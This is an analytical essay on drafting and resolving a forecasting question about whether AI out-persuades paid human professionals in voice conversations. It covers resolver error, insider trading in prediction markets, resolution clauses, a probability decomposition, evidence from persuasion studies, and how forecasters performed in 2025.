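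Even a small error rate matters if the event is unlikely. Suppose an event has a 2% chance of happening and the resolver gives the wrong yes-or-no answer 2% of the time, as in the sample. The question then resolves Yes 3.9% of the time, and half of those Yes resolutions are wrong.

The expert needed an average of 13 minutes per question. That adds up over 1,499 questions, but having an AI decide a single question that people will forecast for two years saves little time. It makes more sense to have an AI search for studies and find the passage relevant to each clause, and to have people decide. If three people each made a mistake 5% of the time, and their mistakes were independent, the majority would be wrong only 0.7% of the time. Their mistakes won't be entirely independent, since all three read the same ambiguous sentence, but if they publish their reasons, forecasters can at least see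 where the ambiguity was.

### Traders who know the result or can change it

*Mantic Monday* argues that insider trading is bad for traders but good for everyone who reads the price, because it makes the price more accurate. *Insider Trading in Prediction Markets* (2026) raises an objection that this argument omits, which is that ordinary traders may leave the market if they think they are always betting against insiders. The objection is stronger for obscure questions, which have few traders to begin with.

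In February 2026, the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission drew attention to two cases in which Kalshi had disciplined traders over fraud and misuse of nonpublic information, according to National Law Review's *Know the Outcome?* (2026). Catching insiders is harder when traders are anonymous. *Mantic Monday* describes a Polymarket account that got 22 of 23 questions about Google's search rankings right and made $1 million. According to the column, the trader must work at Google, but nobody has a good way to find out who it is.

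Researchers running a persuasion experiment can know the result months before the public does. The large UK study took about two months from the end of data collection to publication, and the American election experiment took 13. Researchers can also change how a question resolves without falsifying anything. A researcher who buys 10,000 No shares in the voice question at 60 cents makes $4,000 by posting a positive result in January 2029 instead of December 2028. Someone with Yes shares could fund an experiment on topics where AI is especially persuasive.

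Employees of AI companies know how persuasive unreleased voice models are in internal tests. The companies can also affect the result by denying researchers access or by training a model to decline to persuade. In the conspiracy experiments, GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory it was supposed to promote, and a similar model would do badly in a contest with canvassers.

Traders can also target the resolver or the source. One Polymarket question, on whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad, relied on maps by the Institute for the Study of War. Hours before the resolution, the map showed a Russian advance that had not happened. The market resolved Yes, and the advance then disappeared from the map. The institute said the edit was unapproved and fired a staff member. In a market on a mineral deal between the US and Ukraine, Yes-holders waited until Polymarket's staff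 were out of the office and then pressed the token holders to vote Yes. An employee recommended No with two minutes left, which was too late to change the vote, so the company switched its recommendation to Yes.

A forged preprint posted on the last day of 2028 would be the equivalent for the voice question. People would have the three months between the deadline and the resolution date to expose it, and the panel could ask the ethics board whether the study took place.

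Keeping the stakes small gives people less reason to manipulate the outcome, but it doesn't deter those who don't care about the money. Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, once ended a call with investors by reading out a list of words that people had bet on him saying. The market was worth about $50,000, and he was worth about $10 billion. He later described what he did as trolling.

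For a study with a schedule, the simplest protection is to close forecasting before the first conversation takes place. Without one, the writer might want to close the question retroactively, once it is clear when the study began. Metaculus permits this only when the timing doesn't affect the outcome, as with the success of a delayed rocket launch. The voice question doesn't qualify, because it depends on whether a study appears in time, and later studies will test better models. It needs rules about who can take part instead. These clauses would complete it:

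> 14. **Outcomes.** The question has three options instead of Yes and No. "AI leads" is correct if the eligible experiments meet both conditions. "No lead shown" is correct if at least one experiment is eligible but at least one condition is not met. "Not tested" is correct if no experiment is eligible.
> 15. **Resolver.** A panel of three people, named before the question opens, decides by majority. At least one member has run survey experiments and at least one has resolved forecasting questions. The panel resolves the question at the end of March 31, 2029, UTC, and publishes its decision on each clause. If a member leaves, the other two choose a replacement.
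> 16. **AI assistance.** The panel may use AI programs to search for studies and extract figures. A member checks every passage that the decision relies on.
> 17. **Conflicts of interest.** Panel members, people who run or fund a potentially eligible study, and employees of a company whose model such a study tests may not trade on this question or compete for prizes. They may post forecasts under their own names, but the platform leaves those forecasts out of the combined forecast.

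## Estimating a probability and reading the answer

A probability of 70% or 80% on the finished voice question is probably far too high, even for a forecaster who is fairly sure that AI persuades better by voice than professionals do. AI could be better without anyone running an eligible study by the end of 2028, and a study could miss a real difference.

### Splitting the forecast into parts

For "AI leads" to be the correct option, an eligible study has to appear in time and find a lead. It can find one because AI really is better, or by luck when AI isn't:

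P(AI leads) = s × [e × d + (1 − e) × f]

Here s is the chance that an eligible study appears, e is the chance that the lead is real, d is the study's statistical power, and f is the chance of a false positive. As an illustration, take 35% for s, 70% for e, 80% for d and 2.5% for f:

0.35 × (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.025) = 0.35 × 0.5675 = 0.199

So someone who is 70% confident that AI is better should forecast about 20%. On the three-option version of the question, the same numbers give 20% for "AI leads", 15% for "No lead shown" and 65% for "Not tested".

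The formula assumes that every real lead is the same size, which inflates the forecast. A study with 80% power to detect a lead of 1.6 points has about 29% power to detect a lead of 0.8 points. If the two sizes are equally likely, average power is about 54% and the forecast drops to 14%. The formula also assumes that researchers are equally likely to run the study whether AI is better or worse, which is doubtful if they run pilots first.

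### Will an eligible study appear?

No eligible study has appeared in the roughly two and a half years since OpenAI introduced GPT-4o, which can hold a live spoken conversation. The question's window is two years. If we know nothing else about how often such studies happen, and treat every possible rate as equally likely beforehand, the chance of at least one in that window is 2 / (2 + 2.5) = 44%. The study must also satisfy all the clauses about pay, practice time and return rates. If the chance of that is 80%, the overall probability is about 35%.

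The 80% is generous unless the researchers have read the question. But persuasion research has sped up a lot since 2024. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (December 2025) had only 12 results available for comparing model families. Within the next year, two teams published voice experiments, and Hackenburg and colleagues published almost 19,000 typed conversations and listed spoken and face-to-face conversation first among four directions for future research.

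Publication delay matters less because preprints count. Hackenburg and colleagues finished their last experiment on May 13, 2026 and posted the paper in June. They ran a follow-up survey in September and had added it to the paper by November. Another team, discussed below, took about four months to go from its last survey to its paper. At that pace, researchers would have to finish their follow-up by the end of August 2028, and hold their last conversations by the end of July.

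### Is the lead real?

The best evidence is the September follow-up to the typed conversations. Among the people who answered it, AI had shifted attitudes by 12.9 points on the day of the conversation, and human persuaders had shifted them by 7.3. Five to ten months later, AI's effect was 1.9 points and the humans' effect was 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. About 27% of AI's original lead over the humans remained, and presumably more of it remained at 28 days. A probability of 70% would be too low if the voice question were about typed conversations.

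The case for caution is that when AI had to write at the speed and length of coached debaters, it only tied with them, and speech takes away much of its speed advantage. People may also be more persuasive when listeners can hear them. Hackenburg and colleagues cite some evidence against this. Large studies have found that video persuades only slightly better than text, and that adding skilled, nonjudgmental listening to a video conversation doesn't help. A forecaster could defend anything from about 50% to 80% for e.

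An eligible study would probably test models from 2027 or 2028, so the estimate also depends on whether newer models persuade better. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared AI conversations with a real campaign video in August 2025. On whether illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition, the video raised support by 13.5 percentage points and the four AI models raised it by 20.3 on average. A similar earlier experiment with Claude 3.5 had found no clear difference between AI and campaign advertising. That suggests newer models persuade better, though a seven-turn conversation has an advantage over a video of under a minute.

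The researchers ran a second experiment in November with newer models from three of the four companies. The table shows the percentage-point rise in the share of people who took the AI's side. The August figures are averages over the two sets of instructions the researchers gave each model.

| Company | August model | Effect | November model | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.9 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.7 |
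| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.3 | Gemini 3 | 14.7 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 | 14.9 | GPT-5 | 15.6 |
| xAI | Grok 4 | 15.2 | Grok 4 | 11.8 |

The November test was probably harder than the August one, which may be why the raw scores show no clear progress. Grok 4 was in both experiments and lost 3.4 points. In August, the AI argued the same side of each issue to everybody, whereas in November it argued against whatever the participant already believed. Relative to Grok 4, the models from all three other companies improved: Claude's lead grew from 3.7 points to 6.9, Gemini's grew from 2.1 to 2.9, and GPT went from slightly behind to 3.8 ahead. This is only weak evidence of progress, because the November estimates have standard errors of three to five points. Chen and colleagues conclude that gains in general capability are driving a substantial increase in persuasiveness, but two experiments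 with different designs can't establish that.

Other evidence suggests that size alone brings slow gains. In the large UK study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that training a model with ten times as much computing added about 1.6 points to its effect. If 27% of that lasted, the gain at follow-up would be 0.4 points. They also found that a developer's later training can matter more than the model's size. The meta-analysis found no significant difference between GPT-3, GPT-4 and Claude models, but it had only three to five results for each, so it could easily have missed one.

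### Would the study detect it?

The 80% for power is also optimistic. A study with 1,000 people per group, the question's minimum, has about a 43% chance of detecting a lead of 1.6 points. Using 43% instead of 80% would lower the forecast from 20% to 11%.

Power also depends on choices besides sample size. Chen and colleagues told some models simply to persuade and others to persuade with information, the strategy that had worked best in the UK study. The information instruction cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0, while the estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 17.4 to 20.3. Researchers who gave GPT-5 the information instruction could therefore miss a real lead over professionals.

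We can check these guesses against how often preregistered studies report positive results. *Preregistration in practice* summarizes three comparisons in psychology. In two of them, the share of positive results in preregistered studies was 64% and 48%. The third found positive results in 44% of registered reports, which reviewers assess before anyone collects data, and in 96% of ordinary papers. The illustrative numbers imply that 57% of eligible voice studies would find a lead, which is within the range for preregistered work. The 96% rate is a reason not to use the ordinary literature as a guide.

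AI models can also predict a result from the study's plan. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate the participants in 70 survey experiments. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.85, at least as good as human forecasters'. But the voice question has a threshold in points, so its answer depends on the size of the effect, and a correlation can be high even if every predicted effect is twice the true one.

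*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* measures GPT-6 Astra's errors in forecasting 862 results from 21 papers released after its training data ended. The median error was 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for always guessing the average effect in the other papers. The true result fell inside the model's 80% ranges about 80% of the time. Its forecasts tended to be better when the study plans were longer.

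That is impressive, but it may not be enough here. If attitude ratings have a standard deviation of 30 points, an error of 0.053 standard deviations is 1.6 points, which is as large as the lead the voice study would be meant to detect. Such a model could be useful for predicting how far the AI will move people on the day, but it would have trouble predicting whether a small difference between AI and professionals remains a month later.

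### How forecasters did in 2025

The AI Digest survey, which included the annulled question about OpenAI's persuasion rating, is a good test of how well people forecast AI a year ahead. Epoch AI compared the median forecasts with what happened.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research, where 1 is a human expert's solution) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
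| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking tasks) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| OpenAI's cybersecurity rating rises to Medium | 60% likely | Yes |
| OpenAI's model autonomy rating rises to Medium | 65% likely | Yes |
| OpenAI's weapons rating rises to High | 30% likely | Yes |
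| OpenAI's persuasion rating rises to High | 40% likely | Annulled |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasts were good on benchmarks, except for Cybench, and mixed on risk levels. They were about half the true figure for revenue and roughly three times the true figure for public concern. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, by one of the survey's organizers, gives much the same assessment.

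Both halves of this record need some qualification. On benchmarks, about two-thirds of respondents answered after OpenAI announced its o3 model partway through the survey, so they had evidence that earlier respondents lacked. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) point out in *AI 2025 Forecasts* that o3's FrontierMath score had already passed the median that earlier respondents expected for the end of 2025.

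The record on risk levels depends on one decision by the organizers. The average Brier score for the three resolved questions is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. But in May 2025, Binksmith and colleagues planned to annul the weapons question along with the persuasion one, because OpenAI had changed how it tracked that risk. If they had done so, the average would have been 0.14, which looks quite good. Three questions are too few to show much about skill.

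Epoch AI suggests that respondents did worse on real-world effects partly because they had less good data to extrapolate from. Persuasion has the same problem, because experiments keep changing the topics, the listeners and the human opponents, while a benchmark gives each new model the same tasks. A forecaster should therefore expect to do worse on the voice question than the survey's respondents did on benchmarks, even though both have a numerical result.

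### Asking an AI forecaster

AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that Metaculus' team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be chance. A year earlier, the professionals had led by 20 points per question. Choosing the right bots still matters, since a team of all 274 did about 12 points worse than the professionals. Four of the ten professionals also individually outscored every bot.

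The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result in July 2026 (superforecasters are people with an exceptional forecasting record). The comparison is less direct because the institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and had to extrapolate how they would do on newer questions.

These contests mostly consist of ordinary questions about elections, prices and company announcements. The voice question is partly about AI progress, which *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) describes as an anomaly that both human and AI forecasters keep underestimating. In the summer of 2026, for example, they put the chance that AI would solve one of the famous Millennium Problems in mathematics that year at only 5%. Alexander also reports that about a year earlier, AI forecasters did significantly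 worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. "If someone runs the study, will AI win?" is a conditional question.

It therefore makes sense to ask an AI forecaster for the probability of each part and then of the whole. If it gives 35% for a study, 57% for a lead in that study and 40% for the voice question, at least one of the answers is wrong, since the first two multiply to 20%. This takes little time or money. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a detailed forecast of whether the rate of colds would halve by 2040 took five minutes and cost $8. Two companies' systems gave 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. The agreement is reassuring, but all three could share a mistake, and the outcome won't be known until 2040.

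### What a No shows

Once the question has resolved, people will want to reason backwards from the answer to AI's ability. Under the illustrative numbers, a forecaster starts out 70% confident that the lead is real. If it is real, a plain Yes/No version of the question still resolves No 72% of the time, because there may be no study or the study may miss it. The updated belief is the share of all No resolutions in which the lead is real:

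0.7 × 0.72 / 0.801 = 0.63

So a No should lower the forecaster's confidence only from 70% to about 63%, because in 81% of No resolutions, nobody would have run an eligible study.

A No from an eligible study is much stronger evidence. Such a study finds no lead 20% of the time if the lead is real and 97.5% of the time if it isn't:

0.7 × 0.2 / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.975) = 0.32

Confidence falls from 70% to 32%. Some confidence remains because the test would miss one real lead in five. With the minimum sample and 43% power, the same result would lower confidence only to 58%. Anyone who cites a failed test should therefore give its confidence interval. An interval from −0.5 to 0.5 points would rule out a lead large enough to matter, while one from −1 to 3 would not.

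A Yes would raise confidence to about 99%. But it would support only the claim that AI has a lasting lead of at least a point over the professionals who took part, not the broader claim that AI can persuade anyone of anything.

"Not tested" should leave the forecaster at 70% if the decision to run a study had nothing to do with AI's ability. "Not tested" should lower the forecaster's confidence a little if researchers tend to drop the idea after a disappointing pilot, or never write up a study in which AI lost.

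### What a price shows

A market price has the same ambiguity before the question resolves. All three forecasters below would pay about 20 cents for a share in "AI leads".

| | Chance of a study | Chance the lead is real | Power | Forecast | Chance the lead is real after a plain No |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 35% | 70% | 80% | 20% | 63% |
| Ben | 90% | 25% | 80% | 20% | 9% |
| Chloe | 65% | 70% | 43% | 20% | 63% |

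Ana and Chloe think AI is probably better than professionals. Ben thinks it probably isn't, and expects a study to confirm this. A newspaper that reported "forecasters see only a one in five chance that AI out-persuades professionals by voice" would be roughly right about Ben but badly wrong about Ana and Chloe. An AI company could quote the same figure to argue that its voice products are harmless.

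Anyone who cites the price of "AI leads" should also give the price of "Not tested". If that is 65 cents, the traders resemble Ana, and if it is 10 cents, they resemble Ben. Dividing the price of "AI leads" by the combined price of the two options other than "Not tested" gives the chance that a study, if one is done, will find a lead. This is 57% for Ana and 22% for Ben. It can differ from the chance that AI is better. Chloe is 70% confident that AI is better, but her chance of a study finding a lead is only 31% because she expects a weak study.

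### Four questions instead of one

The voice question depends on both whether AI's advantage carries over to speech and whether it lasts. If the answer is "No lead shown", readers can't tell whether the advantage didn't carry over or didn't last. Four narrower questions, all with a deadline at the end of 2028, would be more informative.

| Question | What has to happen for a Yes |
|---|---|
| Voice | AI speaking by voice shifts ratings more than paid professionals do on the same day |
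| Durability | In typed conversation, AI still leads professionals at least 180 days later, in a preregistered follow-up |
| Costly action | More people give £20 or more of their own money to a charity after talking with an AI than after talking with a professional fundraiser |
| Manipulation threshold | Google DeepMind reports that one of its models has reached the critical capability level for harmful manipulation |

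Each question needs criteria as full as those for the voice question. The first three also need a "Not tested" option, and the fourth needs a fallback in case DeepMind drops or redefines the level.

The costly action question requires far more than the £1 at stake in the donation experiment with canvassers. Hackenburg and colleagues gave people from that experiment another £1 about four and a half months later and detected no effect from either the AI or the canvassers. This might not matter to a charity, since it keeps the first donation.

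It would also partly test a prediction by the AI researchers Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that they expect AI not to meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. Giving £20 to charity isn't clearly against anyone's interest, so a Yes would be only mild evidence against their prediction. They predicted the same about forecasting world events, and the essay proposes watching whether AI forecasters pull far ahead of people as a clue to whether AI persuaders will too. The clue is rather weak, because forecasting is limited by how unpredictable the world is and persuasion by how stubborn the listener is.

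In the next table, "No" for the first three questions means that an adequate study found no lead.

| Voice | Durability | Costly action | Manipulation threshold | What it would support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No | No | AI is better at changing what people say today. This matters most just before a vote or a purchase |
| No | Yes | No | No | AI's advantage is real and lasting but depends on text, probably because it can write so much |
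| No | No | Yes | No | AI is good at getting people to act on views they already hold |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | No | AI is broadly more persuasive than professionals, but DeepMind has not judged its own models capable of severe harm |
| No | No | No | Yes | DeepMind has evidence that outsiders lack, or is being cautious. Its report should show which |
| Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | No | Almost nothing about whether AI beats professionals |

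People could easily disagree about the fourth row, with some citing the three wins over professionals and others the company's finding that the danger level had not been reached. Both could be right, because DeepMind's level also requires a reasonable expectation of severe harm, and someone can be talked into a £20 donation without being harmed.

The four answers are also related, so a forecaster shouldn't treat them as independent. A clear failure by voice should lower the forecast for fundraising by phone, but not by text. If AI wins by voice on the day but the original voice question resolves as "No lead shown", then probably either the lead faded or the follow-up was too small to detect it.

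If each of the first three questions has an independent 65% chance of going untested, there is a 27% chance that all three will, which makes this the most likely combination of answers. The chance is higher if the same few research teams would have to run all the studies, so a funder who wants the set of questions to be informative would do well to pay for at least one study.
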